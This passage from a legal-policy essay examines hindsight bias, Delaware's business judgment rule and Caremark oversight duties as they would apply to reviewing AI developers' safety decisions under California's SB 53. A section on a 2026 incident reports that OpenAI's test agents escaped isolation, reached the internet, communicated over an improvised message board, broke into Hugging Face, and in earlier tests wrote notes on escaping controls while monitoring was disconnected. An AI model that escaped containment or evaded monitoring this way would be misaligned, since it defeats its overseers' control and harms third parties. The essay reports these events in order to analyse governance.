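*A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (Rachlinski 1998) argues that the law already reflects an understanding of the bias. In Rachlinski's restatement of the theory two years later, courts work around the bias because nobody has found a practical way to make a judge or jury forget an outcome. They sometimes exclude later information, such as evidence of repairs a defendant made after an accident. They also look for a norm that existed before the accident, such as an industry custom or a safety regulation, and ask whether the defendant met it. In corporate law, they do not hold directors liable for business decisions that were merely negligent.

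He compares courts with civil engineers, who cannot calculate exactly how much support a building needs and so multiply their estimate by a safety factor of three to eight. The gap between negligence and gross negligence can be understood as a similar margin for error. If hindsight makes an ordinary lapse look like a bad one, a judge who acts only on very bad lapses will still let it pass.

This explains the business judgment rule quite well, and Delaware judges mention hindsight when they justify it. But it is hard to reconcile with another of Rachlinski's conclusions. He argues that courts notice the bias more readily when juries decide, because people see other people's errors more easily than their own. His main example of courts succumbing to the bias is the law on trustees who invest badly, where judges usually decide the facts themselves. Delaware's judges also decide the facts themselves.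 Either they have been unusually alert to their own bias, or the rule rests more on other reasons for deference than his theory suggests.

The safety margin also protects careless developers. In the example of 1,000 decisions, a court so lenient that it never found against a developer would spare the 12 careless ones as well as the 16 careful ones that had bad luck. Some scholars have proposed raising the standard of proof to counter hindsight bias. Rachlinski objects that this would address the effects of the bias without reducing the bias itself, and the same objection could be made to a lenient standard of review.

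He also warned that hindsight can become an excuse for dismissing suits by plaintiffs whom judges dislike. Gulati and colleagues later found evidence of this when they examined more than 300 securities fraud opinions from 1978 to 2002 that used the phrase "fraud by hindsight". Judges applied the phrase mostly where hindsight bias was least likely to matter, and trusted their own impressions of a case as if they were immune to the bias. Gulati and colleagues concluded that judges were using the phrase to dismiss cases early and were not correcting the bias. A regulator who wanted to avoid a fight with a large AI developer could use the same language to drop a case early.

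### Why doctors have no business judgment rule

In a 1994 article comparing malpractice law with the business judgment rule, Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani questioned why doctors should not be protected too if hindsight bias justifies protecting directors. Jurors in a misdiagnosis case know what the patient turned out to have, which makes the symptoms look much plainer than they were. But no court gives the doctor the presumption of good judgment that it gives a board.

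According to Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability*, Arkes and Schipani ended by recommending bifurcation, which splits the trial in two so that jurors can judge the doctor's care before they learn what happened to the patient. Kamin and Rachlinski thought bifurcation might be the only complete cure, but an impractical one, because jurors will guess from the lawsuit that something went wrong. O'Connell and Boutros (2002) made the more direct proposal named in their title, *Treating Medical Malpractice Claims under a Variant of the Business Judgment Rule*. Peters urged caution about any correction, partly because real trials also contain biases that favour defendants.

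The usual reply is that doctors have a different protection, because a court will not normally hold a doctor liable for care that matched prevailing medical custom. Peters (2024) quotes a rationale from a restatement of tort law, that jurors can more easily judge whether a professional followed standard practice than whether the professional acted reasonably. Custom also helps against hindsight bias because it was established before anyone knew how the patient would fare. Boards have no comparable standard practice for most of their large decisions, such as the sale of a railcar company that had more tax credits than it could use.

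This reply is only partly convincing. Jurors learn about medical custom from expert witnesses, who know how the case ended. Researchers have found hindsight bias in physicians assessing a diagnosis and in surgeons appraising cases, so an expert may sincerely remember the standard as stricter than it was. Figures on what doctors did in such cases would be more reliable than an expert's memory. Arkes and Schipani's challenge still holds when a patient is so unusual that no custom applies, because the doctor is then as exposed to hindsight as a board would be but lacks the board's protection.

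### Whether AI developers have customs

AI developers have some common practices. If one of them released a powerful model without testing it for any dangerous ability, a reviewer could point to what its competitors do, and the criticism would depend little on hindsight.

But common practice does not settle how close a developer may let a model come to its threshold, which is the dispute in the invented case. Medical custom develops because thousands of doctors treat similar patients and see what happens to them. There are only a few frontier developers, each new model differs from the last, and severe harm is so rare that they learn little about whether their safety margins are wide enough. Several of them have also weakened earlier commitments, so current practice may differ from last year's. And with so few companies, an industry custom would be little more than what the companies under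 review had chosen to do.

A reviewer could instead judge the decision against the developer's own framework, which the developer wrote before anyone knew the outcome. This works only if the framework contains something definite, such as the 50% threshold. If the developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the reviewer has to decide how high the risk looked at the time, and hindsight distorts that judgment most. Vague wording may therefore protect a developer less after a disaster than its lawyers expect.

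### Hindsight about the process

Process review avoids some of the bias because harm cannot change the answer to a factual question, such as whether the committee's summary included the margin of error. Other questions require judgment, such as whether the margin was so important that somebody should have asked for it, whether the engineers' objections deserved a written reply, and whether one meeting was enough. A reviewer who knows about the harm can misjudge all of these.

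Fischhoff's first experiment shows how this happens. He also asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read no ending and 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas won. When he later told students to ignore their knowledge of a British victory, they believed they would have recognized this fact's importance anyway. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

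Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment that comes closer to process review. Jonathan Casper and his colleagues presented students and adults called for jury service with a lawsuit against police officers over an illegal search. The legality of a search does not depend on what the police find, but both groups sympathised more with the person suing if the police had found nothing than if they had found damning evidence.

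A reviewer of the invented release would face the same difficulty. In the version with harm, they open the file looking for the mistake and are likely to see the two written objections as the warning that the committee ignored. In the version without harm, the same objections look like normal disagreement among engineers, or nobody reads them. A reviewer who knows about the harm can also list the questions that the committee should have asked, because they know which answers would have mattered. The Delaware Supreme Court's list of unasked questions in *Van Gorkom* is persuasive partly because the court already knew what Romans would have said. A disaster also attracts more investigators, who will find more faults because they search harder.

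Corporate law partly offsets hindsight bias by intervening only when the process was grossly negligent. A regulator that held AI developers' processes to a standard of reasonableness would lose that margin for error and would need some other protection against the bias.

### Reviewing decisions before anyone knows the outcome

The surest protection against hindsight bias is to finish the review before there is an outcome. A reviewer who examined the hypothetical release in the week the committee approved it would have the same file in both versions of the story and would not know what came next. If the summary left out the margin of error, the reviewer would record that, and nobody could later attribute the finding to hindsight.

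Early review would also reach decisions that end well, which a regulator who waits for harm never sees. In the example of 1,000 decisions, harm follows only 12 of the 200 careless ones. Such a regulator would never review the other 188, and their developers might conclude that their procedures were fine. They would have little reason to, because the absence of harm lowers the chance that a decision was careless only from 20% to about 19%. A random sample of 100 decisions, reviewed before anyone knew their results, would contain about 20 careless ones, more than the 12 that harm would reveal among all 1,000.

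Reviewers would also learn what an ordinary file looks like. If engineers object in writing to seven releases out of ten, two objections are unremarkable and the reviewer should concentrate on their content. If objections are rare, the committee's silence is much more troubling. A reviewer who reads files only after disasters cannot tell whether objections are common or rare.

After harm has happened, an agency could try to imitate early review by removing the outcome from the file, or by mixing the file with others from releases that ended well. This might work for small incidents, but it would probably fail for a serious one, because anyone qualified to review a frontier model would have heard about the incident and would recognise the model.

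Early review can also be biased. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the gap in their flood experiment could partly reflect a foresight bias, in which people underestimate whatever has not happened yet. In that case, the planning committee might have been wrong and the jurors closer to the truth. The testimony somewhat supports the planners, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years (about 8%) and had never risen as high as the new bridge. But a jam under the bridge was a new danger, and the old records could not show how likely it was. New AI models present the same problem. A reviewer in the week of the release might notice the missing margin of error but dismiss it as a technicality because nothing has gone wrong.

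California's Attorney General can act before any harm occurs, but no state law yet requires an independent reviewer to open the file that early.

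## The board's duty of oversight under Caremark

A company's own directors could review a dangerous decision before its outcome is known, but only if somebody tells them about it. The business judgment rule gives them little reason to ask, because it covers only decisions. Suppose the release committee in the invented example consists of managers, and the directors first learn of the 46% score and the engineers' objections from a newspaper. Shareholders then have no board decision to challenge, and if the law required nothing more of directors, they could best avoid liability by knowing as little as possible.

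In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about price fixing by an equipment manufacturer's employees, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors did not need a system for finding wrongdoing they had no cause to suspect. The Court of Chancery took a stricter view in *Caremark* (1996). Under the modern duty named after that case, directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting major risks, and they must respond to what it shows.

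### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid doctors in ways that prosecutors treated as illegal rewards for referring patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The two sides agreed on a settlement in which the company would make modest changes, such as creating a compliance committee, and the directors would pay nothing.

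Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because he thought the claim was weak. He wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would show a lack of good faith. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

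The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Two men had used accounts at AmSouth, an Alabama bank, to run a Ponzi scheme. Bank employees failed to report the suspicious transactions as federal law required, and AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court said that shareholders in such a case could claim either that the directors had utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one but consciously ignored the red flags it produced. A red flag is a warning that reached the board or officers and called for a response.

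Both claims require bad faith, so the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. A board that sets up a poor reporting system because it misjudged what it needed is careless at worst, but one that knows it receives no information about the company's main danger and does nothing about it may be acting in bad faith. The AmSouth directors won because the bank had a compliance department and a programme for detecting money laundering, and the board received reports on both. The employees' failure did not show that the directors had ignored their duty.

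The court also classified the Caremark duty as part of the duty of loyalty. Meson, an in-house lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out that the charter clauses that spare directors damages for carelessness do not cover disloyalty. So although a Caremark claim is hard to win, it is one of the few claims that could still require the directors of a typical Delaware company to pay damages.

### How courts have applied the duty

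For years, shareholders almost never got past the first stage of Caremark suits. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 its ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

The shareholders had obtained the board's minutes, and the gaps in them were important evidence. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results in the two years before the outbreak, but the minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard of them. Blue Bell replied that regulators inspected its plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court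 rejected this defense and let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

Clovis Oncology's directors, by contrast, had a reporting system. The company had no products on the market and depended heavily on an experimental lung cancer drug. Its trial rules counted a patient as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers announced a response rate of about 60% that included unconfirmed cases, and shareholders alleged that reports to the board showed this. The confirmed rate was between 28% and 34%, and the stock lost about 70% of its value. In 2019 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim that the board had ignored red flags to proceed, partly because the directors were experts who understood the rules their company was breaking.

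In *Boeing* (2021), the same court allowed both kinds of claim. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors received no regular safety reports. After the first crash, they accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the accident largely as a publicity problem. The shareholders alleged that a senior director, David Calhoun, later gave reporters a false account of how promptly the board had responded. Direct evidence of bad faith is rare, but such statements can help to supply it, and the judge saw Calhoun's as a sign that he knew what the board should have been doing.

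Officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day, owe a similar duty. The Court of Chancery held this in *McDonald's* (2023), where shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. An officer's duty usually covers only his own area, but he must report serious warnings upwards. A few weeks later the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had learned of the problem and acted on it. The court did not consider whether they had done enough.

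### How often these claims succeed

Judges still dismiss most Caremark claims. Before shareholders can question any witnesses, they must set out specific facts suggesting that the directors acted in bad faith, and they usually have only the company's formal records to work from. Between June 2019 and September 2021, Delaware courts allowed at least five claims to proceed, which was many by earlier standards. The five included Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing and two cases described in Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. In one, the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, which made parts for electric vehicles, had received years of warnings about the company's accounts. In the other, AmerisourceBergen's board had received repeated warnings about an illegal drug-repackaging business that eventually cost the company $885 million in penalties.

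A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the shareholders might win if their allegations are true. The parties then usually settle. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In July 2025, current and former directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a privacy suit on the second day of trial for an amount later reported as $190 million. These sums give boards a reason to take the duty seriously, but because the cases settle, courts have rarely ruled on what an adequate oversight system looks like.

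The Kandi case suggests that an oversight system that exists only on paper will not protect directors. Kandi had an audit committee, but its members met too rarely and briefly to do the work. But according to Stanford's account, courts generally let boards choose their own system, as long as it is reasonable. Directors therefore get much the same deference on how they oversee the company as on ordinary business decisions.

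### Breaking the law and taking business risks

In each of the successful cases, the company had broken a law or failed to deal with a danger that the law regulated. Shareholders have had much less success when directors failed to foresee that an investment would turn out badly. In *Citigroup* (2009), they argued that the bank's directors had ignored red flags about the American housing market, including falling prices and the failure of mortgage lenders. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims because the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or to evaluate business risk properly.

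This distinction makes sense because banks make money by taking risks. Somebody is always warning that a market will fall, and the warnings that came true look obvious in hindsight. But a company may not choose to break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. The Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in a case about a mine explosion at Massey Energy.

The distinction is harder to apply to a danger that no specific law covers. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and used it to enter customers' systems, including those of federal agencies. SolarWinds' board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but neither reported to the full board about it in the two years before the attack. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim. It found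 that the board's oversight was poor but not in bad faith, and that the shareholders had not shown that the company's weak security broke any law.

The judge left open the narrow possibility of an "extreme hypothetical" in which a business risk was so grave that ignoring it might amount to bad faith. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that some AI risks could qualify. A risk of mass deaths would fit more naturally than a data breach. But no court has held directors liable on this basis, and shareholders would much prefer to base a claim on a violation of the law.

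### Whether SB 53 makes safety a legal matter for boards

California's SB 53 gives shareholders such a law, at least in part, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If the model in the invented example had scored 58% and the developer had released it without the promised safeguards, the developer would have broken California law even if nobody was hurt. Before 2026, the same release would have broken only a voluntary promise, and the directors could have called it a business risk.

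The act's low maximum penalty matters less here because Delaware law treats knowingly breaking the law for profit as disloyal, whatever the penalty. Directors therefore may not violate the act even if they expect an early release to be worth far more than the fine. If they do, they could owe the company the resulting losses, which might be much larger than the fine.

SB 53 also makes it harder for a board to have no reporting system. After *Marchand*, directors should monitor legal duties that are central to the business, and a company that mainly trains frontier models would struggle to argue that its safety framework is not central. *The Ungovernable Machine*, which concerns AI systems that modify themselves, recommends that the company's chief lawyer tell the board about the act and present safety as a legal obligation. A board that was never told and a board that ignored the advice both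 have a governance problem, but Stanford Law School sees bad faith only in the second. This distinction could tempt a lawyer to keep quiet, although doing so might breach the lawyer's own duty as an officer under *McDonald's*.

The Meta case is probably the closest precedent. In 2012 the company accepted a Federal Trade Commission order that required it to keep certain privacy promises and run a privacy programme. It later paid a $5 billion penalty over claims that it had broken the order, and shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had knowingly let this happen. In 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the suit. SB 53 similarly turns a company's promises into legal duties, although the developer writes them without negotiating with a regulator.

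A developer's breach of SB 53 does not, however, prove that its directors acted in bad faith, and Stanford's account advises shareholders to treat a breach as one factor among others. The act also makes it illegal for a developer to depart from its framework, but not to take too much risk. If a developer set its threshold far too high, followed it, and a disaster resulted, its shareholders would be in roughly the same position as Citigroup's. In the invented example, the release at 46% was within the framework, so on the facts given, a board that heard nothing about it missed a business risk rather than a violation of the act.

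### Whether vaguer frameworks mean fewer red flags

If a safety problem becomes a legal one when a developer breaks its own framework, the developer might protect its directors by writing a framework that is hard to break. When the framework requires extra safeguards above a 50% threshold, a board paper reporting a 58% score and no extra safeguards is a red flag that any director can recognize. If the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the paper would report the same score along with management's opinion that the existing safeguards were appropriate, and a director could honestly accept that opinion.

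A 2024 decision about the credit bureau TransUnion supports this worry. A federal regulator had accused the company of breaking an order about how it marketed its products, and shareholders brought a Caremark claim. The board had received reports about the company's efforts to comply and its disagreement with the regulator. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because these facts did not suggest bad faith. Directors can more easily believe honestly that their company is complying when a text leaves more room for disagreement about what compliance means.

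A vaguely worded framework does not remove every warning, and directors must still have some system for hearing about the company's central risks. SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter, except any director whom a report accuses. Employees can use this channel to report a serious danger even if the framework is too vague for the company to have violated it. Abrams, who manages claims for an insurer of company directors, expects that whistleblower protections and a trail of internal complaints could contribute to Caremark suits.

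A vague framework would therefore change the kind of red flags the board receives more than their number. The board would see fewer documents showing that the company had broken a numerical commitment, and relatively more in which an employee considers something dangerous. Courts treat an employee's concerns of this kind more like the housing market warnings in *Citigroup*, so directors who dismissed them would have a better defence.

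A developer can achieve something similar by narrowing its framework. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since 2023, and in May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compared the two. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer framework largely covers models it releases. The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside parties on evaluations, whereas in the newer one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

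The campaign calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Its comparison shows that OpenAI promised less in the document it wrote for the statute, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI may have been limiting its legal exposure, or it may have thought that a legal document should contain only what the law requires. Either way, a director who learned that the company had broken a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would have a weaker reason to treat the breach as a violation of SB 53.

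### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board-level safety committee is one of the few such bodies with much public information available. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. A few months later, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body. According to The Decoder, its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

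The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. In the campaign's summary of the two agreements, these include the following:

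- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety in both development and release, and can require safeguards or halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may observe meetings of the company's board.
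- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

Ordinary corporate law lets directors weigh the profits from an early release against its risks, but the condition about shareholders' interests bars OpenAI's directors from doing so on safety questions. A decision record showing that they did would be evidence against them, although OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety question.

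Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. This is stronger evidence of oversight than the directors of Blue Bell or Boeing could show.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough independence or support. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. But OpenAI may have provided staff without announcing it, and the campaign accepts that much of the relevant information is not public.

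The nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could bring an ordinary Caremark suit on its behalf to enforce the committee's duties. The company's shareholders could sue its directors, and because the boards overlap so much, a warning given to the committee would reach several of those directors. Making the nonprofit itself do its job falls mainly to the two attorneys general.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

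The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, is a real case on which to test the doctrine. The most detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26. News coverage adds details, chiefly Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The "agents" in these accounts are copies of AI models working on tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet.

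| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and one used an improvised message board | An internal team | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
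| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal software service | The security team | Removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, after which hacking tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data |
| July 19–20 | A security alert showed unusual use of credentials | Security staff | Began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents |

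The main intrusion took place between July 11 and July 13, so people at OpenAI had noticed three warnings before it. OpenAI accepts that it responded badly. In the technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which is closer to an admission of fault.

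None of these accounts describes a director being warned before the break-in. The committee's first publicly known involvement came afterwards. On July 24, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

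Critics have claimed more than these facts establish. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion. They cited notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's controls, and earlier tests in which monitoring had been disconnected. They relied on press reports and did not claim that any director knew of these things, so they were not using "red flag" in the Caremark sense. The campaign infers from the June and July warnings that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI found that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, which supports the claim that it was avoidable. Hindsight distorts judgments about whether it was foreseeable, especially for the team in May, which had only a small part of the picture.

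A claim that OpenAI's directors ignored red flags would probably fail on the public facts. Shareholders would need to show that the directors received the warnings and consciously did nothing. The staff who judged on June 27 that the test could continue may have been badly wrong, but the AmSouth directors' victory shows that an employee's mistake does not establish bad faith by the board.

The same facts support a claim about the reporting system somewhat better. At Blue Bell, managers knew about the listeria and the board did not, and the court took this as a sign that the board had no way of finding out. At OpenAI, the news of late May did not even reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage. The committee's publicly known interventions all concern releases, but the agents escaped during internal testing. If the committee's minutes showed that it had never asked for reports about tests,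 shareholders could argue that the board had failed to monitor a central danger. OpenAI would answer that it had a working safety committee whose remit covered development, and that a gap in a system is not an utter failure to have one, which is a stronger defense than the one the SolarWinds directors won with.

Individual officers might be at greater risk of liability than the directors, since some may have known more. But those responsible for security responded to the July outage by closing the route they had found and rebuilding the service. Under *McDonald's*, shareholders would have to show that an officer knew this response was inadequate or deliberately kept the warning from the board.

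After July 21, the directors could no longer plausibly say they did not know their models could escape from a test. If a model escaped again, a court would look at what the directors had done since then, just as a court looked at what Boeing's board did after the first crash. OpenAI paused some training and wrote clearer rules about who must hear of a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert might have led to a pause under that rule, depending on the severity the system assigned it.

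A reporting system also depends on employees being willing to report. In early October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that examined the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

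The three dismissed researchers published a letter on October 8 warning that dismissals like theirs made colleagues afraid to speak up, and urging OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they addressed it to the board and the Safety and Security Committee, among others. So whatever the truth about the dismissals, the directors have received a public warning about their own reporting system. They don't have to agree with it, but they would be unwise to leave no record of looking into it.

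### Shareholder suits against AI developers' boards

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI oversight by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No such decision appears to have followed, and no shareholder is publicly known to have sued the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic over safety.

The closest case is a shareholder suit against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which Eslinger (2026) reported on November 12 in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The shareholders say the directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. Because they allege lawbreaking, the suit falls on the stronger side of the *Citigroup* line, but it does not concern catastrophic risk. It is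 at an early stage in a federal court in California. A 2024 suit by Tesla shareholders, described in Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'*, is less similar because it alleges a conflict of interest, accusing Musk of diverting staff and computer chips to his own AI company.

Other plaintiffs have brought safety suits against AI companies for harm to the public or to users, so they do not have to prove what any director knew. In November, nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* also describes suits against OpenAI by Florida and by a group of eight other states.

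Shareholder suits are lacking partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies, with far fewer shareholders than Boeing or Meta and hardly any who invested without prior ties to the company. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would create many more potential plaintiffs. But a shareholder bringing a derivative suit must normally have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, so investors who first buy shares at the listing could not sue over what the board did or failed to do in the summer of 2026.

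## Whether the reasons for deference hold when the public bears the risk

Shareholders who sue over an unsafe release want compensation for what the company lost. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would have claims of their own. The business judgment rule would hardly affect those claims, because it shields directors from suits brought for the company or its shareholders and does not protect the company from suits by people it injures. The legal scholar Schwarcz points out in *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking* that the rule applies mainly to derivative suits under state law.

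### What injured people have to prove

Injured people usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The formula in the drawbridge experiment, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose and sank. Suppose the extra safeguards in the invented release would have cost $2 million and removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5 billion in harm. They would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, so a reasonable developer would have paid for them. A jury could find the developer negligent on that basis even if its committee had followed an excellent procedure.

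The developer also could not rely entirely on having done what its competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

The law can be stricter still when a company breaks a statute that protects the public. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court may hold a senior executive liable for the company's violation without proof of personal wrongdoing. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction for his company's shipment of contaminated food.

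Anyone who wants courts to defer to AI developers on safety therefore has to say whether they mean in suits by injured people or in suits by the state. In suits by injured people, deference would replace reasonable care with a more lenient test and take away protection they have now. Under SB 53, the state can hold a developer only to what the developer's framework says, so even lenient review of how the developer made a decision would add to the state's power. The reasons for deference would have to be much stronger to justify reducing injured people's protection than to justify adding lenient review by the state.

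### Whether judges know enough

In 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court gave this reason for deferring to directors: "The judges are not business experts." *Why agents need discretion* (Engert and Goldlücke, 2014) lists judges' lack of expertise among the standard justifications for the rule. This justification is stronger for a model's test results, which are harder for a judge to interpret than the price of a railcar company.

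But judges are not experts in surgery or bridges either, and they decide negligence cases about both with the help of expert witnesses. A specialist regulator could also hire people who run such tests for a living. So lack of expertise is a better reason for caution in a court than in a well-staffed agency.

Expertise is a reason to defer only on questions that the developer can answer better. The developer's engineers know more than any outsider about what a score of 46% means, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. Schwarcz (2016), in *Misalignment*, concedes that managers are worse at predicting effects on the public than effects on their own company, and concludes that they need legal protection if the law asks them to try. That protection is fair to managers, but if they are worse at predicting public effects, a court has less expertise to defer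 to on that question.

### What happens when courts make mistakes

Courts sometimes condemn good decisions, and managers who fear this will avoid risks worth taking. Engert and Goldlücke modeled this argument formally. Shareholders hire a manager to choose between a safe project, which leaves the company no better or worse off, and a risky one, which brings either a gain or a loss. With some effort, the manager can learn the chance that the risky project will succeed. If it fails, the shareholders may sue, and the court estimates what that chance was, with a random error. The manager must pay if the estimate falls below the standard the court has set.

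In Engert and Goldlücke's model, the manager dislikes risk more than the shareholders do. If the court's estimates are poor, a manager who took a worthwhile risk may still be held liable. The shareholders then have to pay more to make the job attractive, or accept a manager who is too cautious. Engert and Goldlücke prove that courts should impose no liability for bad judgment if their accuracy is below a certain cut-off, and that some liability is worthwhile above it. If the manager's pay is a salary plus a fixed share of the company's results, courts should never impose such liability, however accurate they are.

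In the basic model, the court can see perfectly whether a manager gathered information, and it should always penalise one who did not. The main results still hold if the court makes some mistakes about this, as long as it is accurate enough. Delaware courts do something similar when they review the process behind a decision but not its merits, though Engert and Goldlücke admit that a court may struggle to tell real diligence from a pretence of it.

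The model leaves out harm to outsiders because its court sets the standard that is best for shareholders. Suppose a project would gain $100 million if it succeeded and lose $20 million if it failed. Shareholders come out ahead on average if the chance of success is above 17%. If failure would also do $1 billion of harm to other people, the project is worthwhile overall only if the chance of success is above 91%. Between those two figures, a manager who serves the shareholders well would go ahead with the project and make society worse off on average, so the caution that counts as excessive in the model would be an improvement.

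A court that makes many mistakes might therefore still be worth having when outsiders bear the loss. The model does not prove this, because only the shareholders and the manager can be hurt in it. For the same reason, its case for leniency does not carry over to AI safety without a separate argument.

The model also suggests that the company should pay, rather than individual managers. In the model, if courts are too strict, shareholders change the manager's pay to make risk attractive again. A developer's shareholders would have the same motive, so they could use bonuses to offset part of any damages a court imposed on individual managers, but they could not do this with damages or penalties imposed on the company itself.

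### What shareholders can do and the public cannot

In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court reasoned that larger profits often come with larger risks, and that shareholders do not want the law to make managers overcautious. An investor with stock in fifty companies can absorb the failure of one. This reasoning largely does not apply when the danger is an engineered epidemic, because nobody can spread that risk across a portfolio.

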